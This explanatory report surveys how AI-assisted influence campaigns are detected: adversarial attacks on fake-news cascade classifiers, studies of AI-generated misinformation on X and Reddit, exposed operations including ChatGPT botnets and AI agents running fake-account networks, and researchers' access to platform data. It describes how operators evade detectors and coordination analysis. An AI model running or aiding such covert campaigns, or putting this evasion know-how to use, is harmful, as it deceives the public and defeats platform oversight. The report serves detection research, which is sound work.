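Zhang and colleagues trained classifiers to depend less on a few influential posts. Accuracy under attack rose by about 17 percentage points on average, while accuracy on normal data fell by about 1.4 points. Bi-GCN's accuracy recovered to 88% on the Twitter data and 87% on Weibo. The gain is worth the loss, but the tests covered only one method of attack, and an operator who knew about the defence might find another.

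Retraining on examples of an attack helps less, reducing the damage by about 42% on average in Zeng and colleagues' tests. Even after retraining, the attack lowered Bi-GCN's average estimated probability that a fake celebrity story was fake from 84% to 54%.

*Large Language Models in Misinformation Ecosystems* (Wei, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes attacks that insert selected comments by real users, so using a text detector to remove machine-written replies would not reliably solve the problem. The survey also cites work on classifiers with mathematical guarantees against poisoned training data, and recommends that researchers judge defences by the resources an attack requires as well as by accuracy.

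Adding replies to fool the classifier could make a campaign easier to find by other means. Suppose a campaign adds 50 replies to each of 100 posts it wants to protect. If the same 50 accounts write them all, every pair of accounts shares 100 conversations, which would stand out in a coordination network. Using new accounts for each post would take 5,000 accounts. None of these studies ran a coordination detector on the attacking accounts, so they did not test this risk.

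## What is known about the spread of real AI-made falsehoods and campaigns

On X, misleading posts with AI-generated content get somewhat more attention than other misleading posts. The large studies behind this finding count likes and reposts but don't trace who passed each post on, and most of the AI content they cover is images and video. We know about real campaigns from a handful of exposed operations. Where the method of discovery is public, investigators relied on mistakes in the text, email addresses or chatbot logs rather than on how the posts spread.

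### Attention on X

*Characterizing AI-Generated Misinformation on Social Media* (Drolsbach, Demirel and Pröllochs, 2025) examined 82,076 posts on X from January 2023 to January 2025 that had a helpful Community Note. Users write these notes to explain why a post is misleading, and X displays a note only after raters with differing viewpoints agree that it is helpful. The researchers used a language model to read the notes and counted a post as AI-generated if at least one helpful note mentioned AI-generated content. By this measure, 6,024 posts (7.3%) were AI-generated.

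The table compares these posts with the other misleading ones. An impression is one display of a post to a user. The adjusted figures allow for differences in subject, tone, type of media, account and month. The last row shows reposts per impression.

| AI-generated posts compared with the rest | Plain average | Adjusted |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Likes | 48% more | 19% more |
| Impressions | 40% more | 12% more |
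| Reposts | 17% more | 16% more |
| Reposts per impression | 17% fewer | 3% more |

Drolsbach and colleagues conclude that AI-generated misinformation is more likely to go viral. The last row suggests that this is mostly because X displayed it more often. It received fewer reposts per display on the plain averages, and about as many after adjustment. The 3% is only a rough figure because it combines two separate statistical models. By comparison, Vosoughi and colleagues estimated that the odds of a retweet were 70% higher for a false story than for a true one.

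The AI-generated posts came from smaller and younger accounts, which had 596,041 followers on average, compared with 881,884 for the rest. A few celebrities can raise such averages, but the figure is still far higher than for the accounts with few or no followers that OpenAI traced to Chinese operations.

The posts also spread unusually widely. They averaged about 1,600 reposts and 2.8 million impressions, while the average Twitter cascade in Goel and colleagues' data had 1.3 nodes. A post that nobody sees doesn't get a note, so the study can't show how often AI-generated posts fail to spread.

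Notes are also more likely to appear on AI content that readers can expose. A reader can fairly easily link to the original of a doctored photo, but would find it very hard to show that a chatbot wrote a sentence. Only 12.6% of the AI-generated posts, or about 760, had no image, video or animation attached, and some of those linked to media elsewhere. The study therefore provides evidence about deepfakes and other synthetic media, but almost none about machine-written text.

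Many of the posts may not have been disinformation either, since plenty of people who share an absurd AI picture presumably know it is fake. Nearly a fifth of the posts were about entertainment, and the language model that labelled them rated 77% as hard to believe, compared with 62% of the other misleading posts.

### More likes than reshares

*The Synthetic Media Shift* (Chrysidis, Papadopoulos and Papadopoulos, 2026) introduces CONVEX, a newer dataset that covers a longer period. It contains notes about misleading images and videos up to January 2026, and it divides the posts into real media with a false caption, edited media, and AI-generated media. CONVEX has about 152,000 entries, but each entry pairs one note with one post, so a post with three notes can appear three times.

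Chrysidis and colleagues call a post viral if its likes, reposts and replies add up to more than those of 99% of posts with the same type of media that month. AI-generated images were 1.56 times as common among viral posts as among all posts, and AI-generated videos 1.25 times as common. An AI-generated image had about a 1.56% chance of going viral, compared with 1% for images overall. With roughly 2,000 image entries a month, about 20 would count as viral, and about five of those would be AI-generated, compared with three if AI-generated images were no more likely than others to go viral.

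This definition of virality mostly measures likes, because posts in Drolsbach and colleagues' data got about seven likes for every repost. A post with 9,000 likes, 500 reposts and 500 replies has the same total as one with 6,000 likes, 2,000 reposts and 2,000 replies, but the second has a repost cascade four times as large. Chrysidis and colleagues found that AI-generated posts drew more likes relative to reposts and replies than falsely captioned posts did. AI-generated posts could therefore be over-represented among "viral" posts and still have ordinary cascades.

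Notes could bias the comparison in either direction. The first note on AI-generated videos appeared after a median of 11.3 hours, compared with 9.1 hours for falsely captioned ones, and the gap for images was similar. Slaughter and colleagues found that notes reduce a post's spread, so AI-generated posts may have had longer to spread before a note slowed them. But raters agreed more readily about AI-generated videos, so less popular ones may also get helpful notes. If they do, a dataset limited to helpful notes, like that of Drolsbach and colleagues, will include more of them and make AI content look less viral than it is.

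CONVEX also leaves out posts that users deleted and posts from accounts that X suspended. If X catches a campaign and suspends its accounts, their posts are missing from the data. Neither study has labels for coordination, so we cannot tell from either one whether the viral posts came from campaigns or from individuals having fun.

Image detectors are also becoming less accurate as image generators improve. Chrysidis and colleagues found this decline over time when they tested specialised detectors, and general models that can analyse pictures, on real and AI-generated images from X. Users who write notes will probably find newer fakes harder to spot too. If so, studies based on notes will miss a growing share of them. Some notes already cite a chatbot's opinion as evidence, so a chatbot's mistake could become a label in the dataset.

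### A nearly perfect score on Reddit

Chauhan, Hong and Vazhaeparambil (2025), in *When GenAI Meets Fake News*, tried to measure cascades. They collected 5,660 image posts from five Reddit communities, including r/conspiracy and r/politics, and grouped them into 1,804 cascades. Their best model predicted whether a cascade would go viral, with an AUC of 0.998. It did not judge whether the images were AI-generated or misleading, so this score does not show how well it could detect AI-made falsehoods.

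It also used measurements of spread to predict spread. Its AUC was 0.995 with data on the cascade alone, such as early resharing, and 0.957 with only the text and images. The researchers left out depth and other features directly tied to virality, but the strongest predictors were the numbers of posts in a cascade that their software had flagged as AI-generated or as misinformation. These counts partly reflect the spread being predicted, because a cascade of two posts can contain at most two flagged posts, while a cascade of 27 can contain 27.

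Chauhan and colleagues mostly assumed the shape of the cascades. Reddit records the source when someone uses its crosspost button, but not when someone posts the same image again. In those cases, the researchers linked each post to the one before it. If three strangers independently found the same picture on another site and posted it to Reddit in March, June and September, the study would record a chain of depth 2.

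This rule produces chains almost regardless of how the posts actually spread. In every category the study reports, the average depth is exactly the average size minus one, as it would be if every cascade were a single chain. A chain's structural virality depends only on its length, so a model that can infer the size can also infer the virality. However, the reported values are not quite consistent, because chains averaging 26.96 posts should have an average structural virality of at least 8.6, but the study gives 7.14.

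That figure is for cascades flagged as both AI-generated and misleading, which were by far the largest. Cascades with only the AI flag averaged 5.13 posts, and those with only the misinformation flag 2.58. Chauhan and colleagues conclude that AI imagery and misinformation together are exceptionally viral, but they don't explain how they labelled a whole cascade. If one post with each flag was enough, large cascades would often get both by chance. For example, if each post had a 10% chance of getting each flag, a cascade of 27 posts would have both flags 89% of the time, and a cascade of two posts only 4%.

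The figures for individual posts avoid this problem, and they show the opposite pattern. Posts with only the AI flag averaged a score (upvotes minus downvotes) of 1,809, compared with 6,321 for posts with neither flag. AI imagery may therefore attract more attention on X and less on Reddit. But the communities differ greatly in size and taste, and the comparison doesn't adjust for that.

### What a study of machine-written text would need

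None of these studies compares the diffusion trees of machine-written and human-written text, and there is no strong reason to expect a difference. People decide whether to reshare a post based on what they can see, so if they can't tell that a chatbot wrote it, its authorship can't directly affect their decision. Authorship could still have an indirect effect, for example if chatbots write more persuasively or if the people who use them have different audiences.

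Unlike text, a strange or striking image can attract attention because it looks artificial, so the findings from X shouldn't be applied to text.

A fair comparison would need reliable labels, and text detectors are too weak on single posts to provide them. AI companies have better information because they can match text their models generated with posts that later appeared online. Researchers would also have to match cascades by size and compare posts from the same or similar accounts, since popularity explained most of the difference in how widely the AI-written posts that OpenAI tracked spread.

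### Slips, email addresses and a bot farm

Kai-Cheng Yang and Filippo Menczer of Indiana University found the earliest well-documented botnet to use ChatGPT because some of its accounts had posted the chatbot's refusals unedited. *Anatomy of an AI-powered malicious social botnet* (2023) describes the botnet, which they called fox8 after one of the websites it promoted. ChatGPT at the time often declined requests with the phrase "as an AI language model". Yang and Menczer searched Twitter for the phrase, inspected the accounts that had used it, and identified 1,140 that belonged to the botnet.

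The fox8 accounts used stolen photos and promoted suspicious websites, many about cryptocurrency. Text detectors could not tell them from human accounts. Their behaviour was much more revealing, because they replied to and retweeted each other so often that they formed a dense cluster. A coordination network could have shown this cluster without any text analysis.

This is the best evidence from a real AI-run botnet that such methods can work, but Yang and Menczer already knew where to look. It would be harder to find the same cluster among millions of accounts, many of them belonging to fans who constantly retweet each other. Yang and Menczer's search also tended to catch careless operators, because a filter that deleted any post containing "AI language model" would have defeated it. It's unclear how many ordinary people saw the posts.

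In July 2024 the US Justice Department announced that it had seized two web domains and searched 968 accounts on X belonging to a Russian bot farm. The operators had used the domains to create the email addresses they needed to register the accounts. Western agencies said in a joint advisory that the farm's software, Meliorator, could generate fictitious people in bulk and have them post, like and repost automatically. Some of the bots repeated what other bots had posted.

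Repeated reposting of this kind should show up in a coordination network, whereas a single cascade would probably show little. A shared email domain is much stronger evidence than similar behaviour, because sincere activists may reshare the same posts but don't register their accounts through a bot farm's private mail server. Normally, only the platform and investigators with legal powers can see registration records. The announcement did not estimate how many people the bots had reached.

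Nitzberg (2026), in *X reveals foreign adversary behind fake accounts disseminating anti-data center messaging*, reports that X's safety team uncovered a much larger farm in 2026, with 200,000 suspected Chinese accounts. Only 200 of them were posting in ways that could manipulate the American debate about AI and energy. OpenAI had banned users behind similar messages about data centres in June, but this doesn't show that the two companies found the same operation or that AI wrote the posts X found.

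According to TechRadar's *X says it found and took down a Chinese bot farm* (2026), the 200 accounts amplified posts by real Americans. If a propagation classifier flagged one of those cascades, removing the original post would punish someone with a sincere complaint about an electricity bill. Comparing the resharers across many such posts would be more useful, and even star cascades would provide enough data for that.

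### Planted articles and unwitting staff

OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published on 8 October 2026, describes a Russian operation in Latin America and an Iranian one that used fake journalists. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks*, notes that they are the first influence campaigns OpenAI has considered high-impact. The company rated the Russian operation 5 and the Iranian one 4 on a severity scale from 1 to 6.

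OpenAI learned about the Russian campaign mainly from the operators' progress reports. They used ChatGPT to write these reports to a superior, but in most cases OpenAI did not see them use it to produce campaign material, according to Bot Mutiny's blog post *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). The reports gave details of campaigns that nobody had previously attributed to Russia, according to Huo's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026).

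The operators ran a front organisation called the Social Research Center, apparently through an invented person named Mia Clark. It presented itself as a research platform on the Indian diaspora in Latin America. Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, reports that the centre's local employees seem not to have known they were working for Russians. Much of what it published was apparently their own research.

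A text detector would have correctly passed that research, and a fact-checker might have too. The deception was about who ran the centre and why. The operators also used ChatGPT to create fake leaked documents, which a fact-checker would have been more likely to catch.

The Iranian operation invented seven Western journalists and placed nearly 100 articles under their names, about 14 each, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says Iran, Russia influence ops busted* (2026). Its operators also posted comments in bulk. Methods for detecting coordination are designed to find this kind of activity, since the same accounts may keep commenting on the same posts.

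Cascade data would probably have revealed little about the articles, because once a genuine news outlet publishes a planted story, its ordinary readers share it and the cascade is largely organic. An investigator would do better to check whether the articles' authors exist. For both operations, some of the evidence of reach comes from the operators themselves. According to an NPR report cited in Bot Mutiny, they said news outlets had picked up their false narratives. Staff have an obvious reason to exaggerate to a boss, though OpenAI's high ratings suggest that it did not think they had made everything up.

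These cases also show that a campaign can rely on AI without posting any machine-written text. In another example, *Production, Persuasion, and Power* (DiResta, 2026) reports that Iranian state propagandists used Anthropic's Claude to draft the doctrine for their influence campaigns. Only the company that provides the model is likely to notice such use, and an operator can avoid the company's notice by downloading a model and running it privately.

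Other operations do use AI to write their content. Wack, Ehrett and colleagues (2025), in *Generative propaganda*, studied a propaganda site with ties to Russia before and after it adopted generative AI. The site published more articles afterwards, and a survey experiment detected no loss of credibility. This is good evidence that AI makes propaganda easier to produce, but more articles don't necessarily reach more people. DiResta considers it an open question whether AI-assisted campaigns change public opinion.

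### Networks run by AI agents

People seem to have directed all the operations above. On 18 September 2026, *The New York Times* reported that this had started to change. The article, *Iran and China Create First-of-Their-Kind Autonomous A.I. Influence Campaigns* (Frenkel, Tan and Volz, 2026), describes groups in Iran, China and Israel that combined freely downloadable Chinese models with AI agents. Hundreds of agents opened networks of fake accounts on Instagram, Facebook, X and TikTok and filled them with false political posts. The article attributes much of this to US officials who were not authorised to speak publicly. They called it one of the first times that agents using Chinese models had handled every stage of a campaign.

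US intelligence agencies and cybersecurity experts traced the networks to state-backed Chinese and Iranian groups and two private Israeli firms, according to *NYT* (2026), The Jerusalem Post's summary of the investigation. Outside researchers can't easily check such work or tell whether it used resharing patterns.

The most detailed information is about IntelEye, a Tel Aviv company that used the Chinese model DeepSeek. Its agents posted both for and against the Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, before an election. IntelEye's co-founder, Maor Sellek, denied that the company runs influence campaigns and described the work as defensive research. He said that IntelEye had bought 10,000 accounts and given the agents control of them, but that only about 1,000 worked. The agents left comments to boost engagement, without much success.

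If Sellek is right, people handled at least one stage, because the company bought the accounts rather than having its agents open them. That doesn't contradict the officials, who may have been referring to the Chinese and Iranian networks. Buying accounts can also remove a useful clue, since old accounts from a dealer needn't share a creation date.

A dataset of reshares alone would have missed IntelEye's comments. One that included replies might have shown the same accounts replying to the same posts, unless the agents chose their targets separately. In Orlando and colleagues' simulation, agents with a common goal mostly reshared each other, even when they didn't know who their teammates were. If real agents behave similarly, their networks should be visible in resharing data. Nobody has published the records needed to test this on the networks in the *Times* report.

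### Do the newspaper and the researchers disagree?

In October 2026, a few weeks after the *Times* article, Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* that there was no clear evidence of fully autonomous AI swarms conducting influence operations at scale. Their references don't include the *Times* investigation, so they may have finished the work without considering it. The two accounts seem to conflict mostly because they use different standards.

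For Schroeder and colleagues, a swarm needs more than a large number of automated accounts. Its agents must keep lasting identities or roles, coordinate, change their behaviour in response to what happens, and share out the work among themselves. The paper sets out four levels of AI use:

1. People use AI to write, translate or vary messages.
2. Many fake accounts have distinct identities and a common message, but people direct most of what they do.
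3. Agents respond to engagement, change their messages or targets, and coordinate with less supervision.
4. Agents also revise the campaign's intermediate goals and keep it going themselves.

The Russian and Iranian operations that OpenAI exposed in October fit the first two levels. The agents in the *Times* report are harder to place. They go beyond the second level in some respects, because they were numerous, coordinated their messages and needed little human help. They also opened accounts automatically, but that does not show that they learned from the public's reaction. Frenkel and colleagues call the campaigns crude, which suggests that any adaptation was limited.

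There is some evidence for the third level. The Jerusalem Post quotes an August report in which Meta described automated systems that "produce, adapt, and distribute content with minimal human intervention". "Adapt" could mean that agents dropped messages that failed, or merely that they translated messages into other languages. Only the first would be a step towards a swarm as Schroeder and colleagues define it.

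The two accounts differ on how far the technology has moved from the laboratory to real use. Schroeder and colleagues call fully autonomous swarms "primarily experimental" and expect operations that combine people and AI to come first. The officials described campaigns already running on major platforms. Both accounts can be right if those campaigns were early, clumsy and only partly autonomous, which is how the *Times* portrays them. IntelEye claims it was doing research, and if that is true, its network was also an experiment.

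The absence of clear evidence is also less reassuring than it sounds, because outsiders see only part of what is on a platform. *More sophistication, less slop*, a report by Two Six Technologies, which sells analysis of influence operations, counts between 5,000 and 11,000 active inauthentic accounts on X for China and about the same for Russia during 2024–2026. It found that their operators were mostly reusing old accounts and had not widely adopted AI agents to create new ones. X itself later found 200,000 suspected Chinese accounts in a single farm. Definitions may explain some of the difference, since many of the 200,000 may have been inactive or posting about other things. But an analyst who can see only a twentieth of the accounts would struggle to rule out a new way of running them.

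Reshare records alone would not show how autonomous a network is, because a thousand accounts that follow one person's schedule can leave the same trace as a thousand run by AI agents. Schroeder and colleagues suggest examining how an operation reorganises after a platform removes some of its accounts. If the remaining accounts took over the removed accounts' roles within minutes, at three in the morning in the operators' time zone, agents would be a more likely explanation than office staff.

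## Which platform data researchers can obtain

Researchers can buy records from X of who reposted what and when, and collect similar records from Bluesky for free. They can use these records to build a coordination network from the accounts still on the platform, but not to draw reliable diffusion trees, because platforms seldom disclose who reshared from whom. Researchers rarely get records of the accounts a platform has removed, which they need to study how a network reorganises after a takedown.

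### Five kinds of record

Methods based on spread use data on who reshared each post, when, and from which account; who follows whom; and who saw each post, or at least how many people did. To study campaigns that a platform has already caught, researchers also need the posts and accounts it removed. The table shows what outsiders could get in late 2026.

| Platform | Reshares with times | Source of each reshare | Follower links | Exposure | Removed posts and accounts |
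| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| X | Yes, for a fee | Original poster only | Current lists, for a fee | Totals | No, and researchers must delete their copies |
| Facebook and Instagram | Totals only | No | Totals only | Totals | No |
| TikTok | Totals for each video | No | Lists for public accounts | Totals | No |
| Telegram | Forwards by public channels | Original channel only | Totals only | Totals | Only if saved beforehand |
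| Bluesky | Yes, free | Usually the original poster only | Yes, free | No | Only if saved beforehand |

X's *Tweet object* documentation confirms that the platform's data produce only star cascades, in which every reshare links directly to the original post. X supplies impressions only as totals, so researchers can calculate how often people reshare a post after seeing it but can't identify who saw it and did nothing.

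On Facebook and Instagram, outside researchers can't look for accounts that keep resharing the same posts, because they see only the number of reshares, not which accounts made them. They have to compare the timing, links or wording of the accounts' own posts. Bluesky makes far more data available, but the AI-run networks that *The New York Times* described were on Instagram, Facebook, X and TikTok.

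### The end of free access

Many of the Twitter studies discussed so far date from when academics could collect data for free through the platform's API (application programming interface), which lets other programs request data. Twitter withdrew free academic access in 2023, and Meta closed CrowdTangle, a widely used tool for tracking public posts, in 2024 (Boutopoulou, 2026, *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access*).

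NetLab UFRJ's *X/Twitter*, an audit by a Brazilian research laboratory, lists X's earlier prices for access to posts. A free plan allowed 100 posts a month, a $200 monthly plan allowed 15,000, and a $5,000 monthly plan allowed a million. In 2026 X moved to charging for each item, as Duong (2026) describes in *X replaces its $200 entry-level API plan with a pay-per-use model*.

NetLab UFRJ thinks X's new pay-per-use system changed little and may have made some projects more expensive. Small projects that need only posts seem better off. At half a cent each, 15,000 posts cost $75 instead of $200, while a million still cost $5,000. Pay-per-use customers can also search X's archive back to 2006, which previously required the $5,000 plan or a negotiated contract. But X charges separately for account details, so a project that needs many of them could well cost more than before.

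The Meta Content Library, which replaced CrowdTangle, lets approved researchers search public posts. Bekavac and Palmieri (2026), in *What X's Corrected Action Under the DSA Fixes on Data Access*, report a test of this library and of TikTok's Research API. During the 2024 US presidential election and the 2025 German federal election, they ran accounts they controlled and recorded everything that Instagram's Explore page and TikTok's For You feed showed them. They then requested the same posts through the library and the API.

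Meta's library leaves out accounts with too few followers, and this rule alone excluded 49% of the Instagram posts in the test. The rule is especially damaging for campaign research, because many campaign accounts have hardly any followers. The test covered only posts that Instagram recommended, so the rule probably excludes a larger share of all public posts.

Meta's research tools can take up to four days to add a new post, which rules out early detection. Meta also allows only 1,000 queries a week, and downloading the comments on a handful of viral posts can use them all.

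The posts that do appear come with much less information than the platform sends to an ordinary user's device. TikTok's tool supplies 32 of 186 data fields, and Meta's supplies 100 of 236 for an Instagram post. The missing fields include moderation labels and labels for AI-generated content, so researchers have to guess at information the platform has already recorded.

### What a thousand cascades would cost

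X charges $0.005 per post and $0.010 per user profile or entry in a list of followers or followed accounts. Xpoz (2026), which sells a competing service, checked these prices on 4 October 2026 and found them unchanged.

A researcher might want 1,000 popular cascades, each with 1,975 reposts, the average for the posts with fact-checking notes that Slaughter and colleagues followed. The simplest tool, X's list of the accounts that reposted a post, returns only the 100 most recent, according to X's *Integration guide*, so it would miss the earliest resharers, who matter most for tracing a campaign. The researcher could instead use a search operator, listed in X's *Search Operators*, that finds reposts of a particular post. X bills each repost as a post.

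| What the researcher buys | Number of items | Cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The original posts and all their reposts | 1,976,000 | $9,880 |
| A profile of every account, if none appears twice | 1,976,000 | $19,760 |
| A list of the accounts that each one follows, if they follow 300 on average | 592,800,000 | $5,928,000 |

A funded project could afford the data in the first two rows, and the posts fit under X's monthly cap of three million for pay-per-use customers. The third row is too expensive. Vosoughi's team used follower lists to reconstruct their trees, and repeating their method on a thousand large cascades would cost about $6 million. The formula that DeVerna and colleagues proposed needs only follower counts, which come with the profiles.

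Small cascades are cheap to collect. A thousand cascades with ten reposts each would cost $55 for the posts and up to $110 for the profiles. Coordination networks cost more because researchers need many posts from the same accounts. The study of the 2019 UK election used 11.3 million tweets, which would now cost $56,500 and, because of the monthly cap, take four billing periods to download. An Enterprise contract has no such cap, but X doesn't publish its price.

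### What buyers may do with the data

X's *Developer Guidelines* forbid using its data to train machine-learning models, except for Grok, the chatbot made by X's sister company. Read literally, this rules out training a propagation classifier. The guidelines also forbid inferring the political beliefs of identifiable users, a common step in studying political campaigns. They do allow academic research on public conversation and mention special terms for academics, so X may not apply these bans strictly to them. But relying on that would be risky, because a customer who loses access must delete all the data they collected within ten business days.

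X's rule on removed content is the most harmful to campaign research. When X suspends an account or removes a post, anyone who has stored that content must delete it within 24 hours. A separate page, X's *Privacy and control are essential*, is slightly less strict, requiring deletion as soon as reasonably possible, or within 24 hours of a request. Under either version, researchers who record a campaign as it happens must delete their evidence once X removes the posts or suspends the accounts.

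The rule also makes published findings difficult to check. Under X's *Restricted Use Cases*, academics may share unlimited numbers of post IDs for non-commercial research. Other researchers can use these IDs to download the posts again, but only if the posts are still up. If a campaign's posts have been removed, a second team trying to repeat the study could therefore recover most of the posts from ordinary accounts but few from the campaign.

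Scraping, or using a program to collect what a website shows to visitors, avoids the API's limits, but X threatens permanent suspension for it in its guidelines. CryptoSlate's *X claims the right to share your private AI chats with everyone* reports that X's terms also set damages of $15,000, three times the API price, for every million posts that someone accesses in 24 hours in breach of the rules.

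### Two routes under European law

The EU's Digital Services Act gives researchers a legal claim to data from the largest services. The European Commission can designate any platform or search engine as one of these services if 10% of the EU's population visits it each month (Peers, 2026, *Digital Services Act*). The Commission added Reddit, Roblox and ChatGPT in August 2026. Bluesky is far too small to qualify.

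Article 40 of the Act gives researchers two routes to platform data. Under Article 40(12), they apply directly to the platform for data that is already publicly accessible. In *Vetted Researcher Data Access*, Ireland's media regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, tells researchers to consider this route first. The Act doesn't define "publicly accessible", and Bekavac and Palmieri report that Meta has changed its own definition three times since launching its research tool.

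Article 40(4) covers data that the platform doesn't publish. Only "vetted researchers" can use this data, and a national regulator decides who qualifies. According to the European Commission (2025), these researchers must belong to a research institution, study either the risks to society that the Act calls systemic or the measures against them, and publish their results for free. Harm to elections and public debate is one of those risks, so a study of disinformation campaigns in Europe could qualify. An investigator without an institution could use only the route for public data.

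The second route could not open without detailed rules, which the Commission set out in a regulation adopted in July 2025 (Van de Kerkhof, 2025, *Unpacking the EU’s Digital Services Act Delegated Regulation on Data Access*). According to *Verified Researchers and Data Access*, from the Croatian regulator HAKOM, the regulation requires platforms to document their data and any changes to it, and to provide access through an API or a secure processing environment. Researchers may request data such as networks of relationships between users, individual histories of exposure, and archives of moderated content. These are similar to the data missing from the table of platforms above.

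Researchers have been able to apply for platform data since 29 October 2025 (RPC, *Enhanced access to platform data under new rules*, 2026). A Commission official told Brandstätter (*First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review*, 2026) that researchers had filed almost 50 requests by 20 May 2026 but had not received any data. On 19 May, the Commission and national regulators met the platforms to help get the first requests started. Seven months is longer than most election campaigns, though it is not long for a new procedure that involves sensitive data.

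### The case against X

The public route has been open for longer and has led to the first penalty. In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million for several breaches of the Act, and Bekavac and Palmieri attribute €40 million of the fine to X's treatment of researchers. The Commission found that X interpreted eligibility too narrowly, handled applications badly, limited how much data researchers could get and for how long, and banned them from collecting public data independently. NetLab UFRJ had a similar experience when it applied in October 2025. It sent several reminders and received a final rejection in December without a reason.

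In July 2026 the Commission accepted X's plan to correct these failures. According to the European Commission's *Commission accepts X’s action plan to comply with Digital Services Act* (2026), X will give eligible researchers free access to public data, process applications faster, and remove contract terms that forbid them from scraping public data. X has six months, until about mid-January 2027, to make these changes and must then submit an independent audit. If X keeps these promises, an eligible researcher would pay nothing for the posts that cost $9,880 in the example above.

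The national regulators on the European Board for Digital Services judged X's plan insufficient overall, particularly its audit measures. The Commission accepted it after clarifying what X must do. Bekavac and Palmieri point out that X promised "appropriate volumes of data" without defining them, and that an auditor could approve the application forms without checking what the API delivers. X could also use technical measures to block scrapers, even if its contract no longer forbids them. Bekavac and Palmieri recommend comparing the API's output with what users see, as they did for Instagram and TikTok.

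The fine is still in dispute. Law360's *US Backs Elon Musk In €120M EU Digital Transparency Case* reports that the US government will join the attempt to overturn it.

### How missing data changes the results

Drolsbach and colleagues found that accounts that posted AI-generated misinformation on X tended to be more partisan than accounts that posted other misleading content, and to follow more public figures with a record of false statements. Both measures depend on which politicians and other public figures an account follows. Because of X's API restrictions, the researchers could calculate them for the accounts behind only 27,985 of their 82,076 posts (34%).

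If those posts are a random third, losing the rest makes the margins of error about 1.7 times as wide. If they aren't random, the estimates could be biased. But the researchers still have all the posts, so they can check whether the authors with scores differ from the others in followers, account age or subject.

The suspended accounts missing from Chrysidis and colleagues' CONVEX dataset are a more serious loss, because studies of campaigns need those accounts most.

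This can distort a coordination network. Suppose a platform has 100,000 accounts, of which 1,000 belong to a campaign. It suspends 800 of the campaign's accounts and, by mistake, 990 others before a researcher collects the data.

| | Before the suspensions | After |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Campaign accounts | 1,000 | 200 |
| Other accounts | 99,000 | 98,010 |
| Campaign's share of accounts | 1% | 0.2% |
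| Pairs of campaign accounts | 499,500 | 19,900 |
| Precision of a detector that catches 80% of campaign accounts and wrongly flags 1% of others | 45% | 14% |

Losing 80% of the accounts removes 96% of the pairs of accounts, because a pair survives only if both of its accounts do. Coordination networks consist of these pairs, so they lose evidence much faster than the number of lost accounts suggests. The detector also appears to perform far worse on the later data, although it hasn't changed.

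The 200 surviving accounts would probably be harder to catch than the 800 the platform removed, since they had already evaded its detection. They are the right accounts to look for if the aim is to find what the platform missed, but the researcher would have lost the 800 known examples to learn from.

Bekavac and Palmieri found that 18% to 23% of the TikTok posts they had recorded became inaccessible within weeks, often for breaking the platform's rules. The rate was roughly twice as high for political posts. Some of the lost posts had millions of views by then. A study that began collecting data a few months after an election would miss these posts.

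### The case for limits, and some replies

Most of the people in any cascade have nothing to do with a campaign. A record of everything they reshared can reveal their politics, religion or health, even if they never wrote about them. Deletion rules protect people who regret a post or close an account because of threats, and a researcher's permanent copy would remove that protection.

These are good reasons to control access, but they don't explain X's practice very well. Bekavac and Palmieri note that X sold equivalent data to anyone who paid $5,000 a month, so it can hardly be too sensitive for researchers whom a regulator has vetted. Even if X should not have sold the data so freely, vetting and a data protection plan are better safeguards than requiring payment.

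A secure processing environment addresses much of the privacy objection, because researchers run their analysis on the system that holds the data and take away only the results. This would suit the study of coordination networks, since a program can compare accounts without anyone learning their names. However, it makes independent checking harder, because a second team would also need permission to use the system.

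Aggregated data is safer still, and it would be enough for comparing the sizes of cascades. It isn't enough for finding coordinated accounts, because that requires comparing individual accounts. But platforms could publish how similar ordinary accounts tend to be at different activity levels, and outsiders could use those figures to check the null models that estimate how much similarity arises by chance.

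The most useful data on removed accounts would be an archive of takedowns, like the ones Twitter published for some state-backed operations. A platform could include accounts it had removed for coordinated deception and still leave out anything ordinary users had deleted. It would also need to include comparable ordinary accounts. Names would need to be replaced with codes, because otherwise a wrongly suspended person would stay on a public list of propagandists.

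Platforms can also object that operators could learn from released data how to avoid detection. The objection is strong against publishing detection rules or verdicts, since the attack that Zeng and colleagues tested improved by learning from a classifier's verdicts. It is weaker against archives of removed accounts, because an operator already knows what its own accounts posted and which ones the platform suspended. The archive would mainly show it how other operators got caught, and a delay of several months would make that less useful.

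Scraping can be misused, because a program that serves a university can also serve an advertiser or a police state. But if scraping were banned, only the platform could check whether its official data is complete. Bekavac and Palmieri needed the copy they had collected themselves to show that half of the Instagram posts were missing from the official data.

### What only the platform can see

A platform knows which users saw a post without resharing it, and it has better records than outsiders of who reshared from whom.

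A platform's strongest evidence about campaigns comes from account data rather than cascades. IP addresses, devices, login times and registration emails (like those of the 2024 Russian bot farm) can connect accounts that never reshare the same post. The platform also keeps records of suspended accounts, so it can recognise an operator who comes back.

A platform can't easily follow a campaign onto other platforms. It also doesn't have access to the prompts that produced the posts, or to chatbot logs like those that exposed the Russian operation in Latin America.
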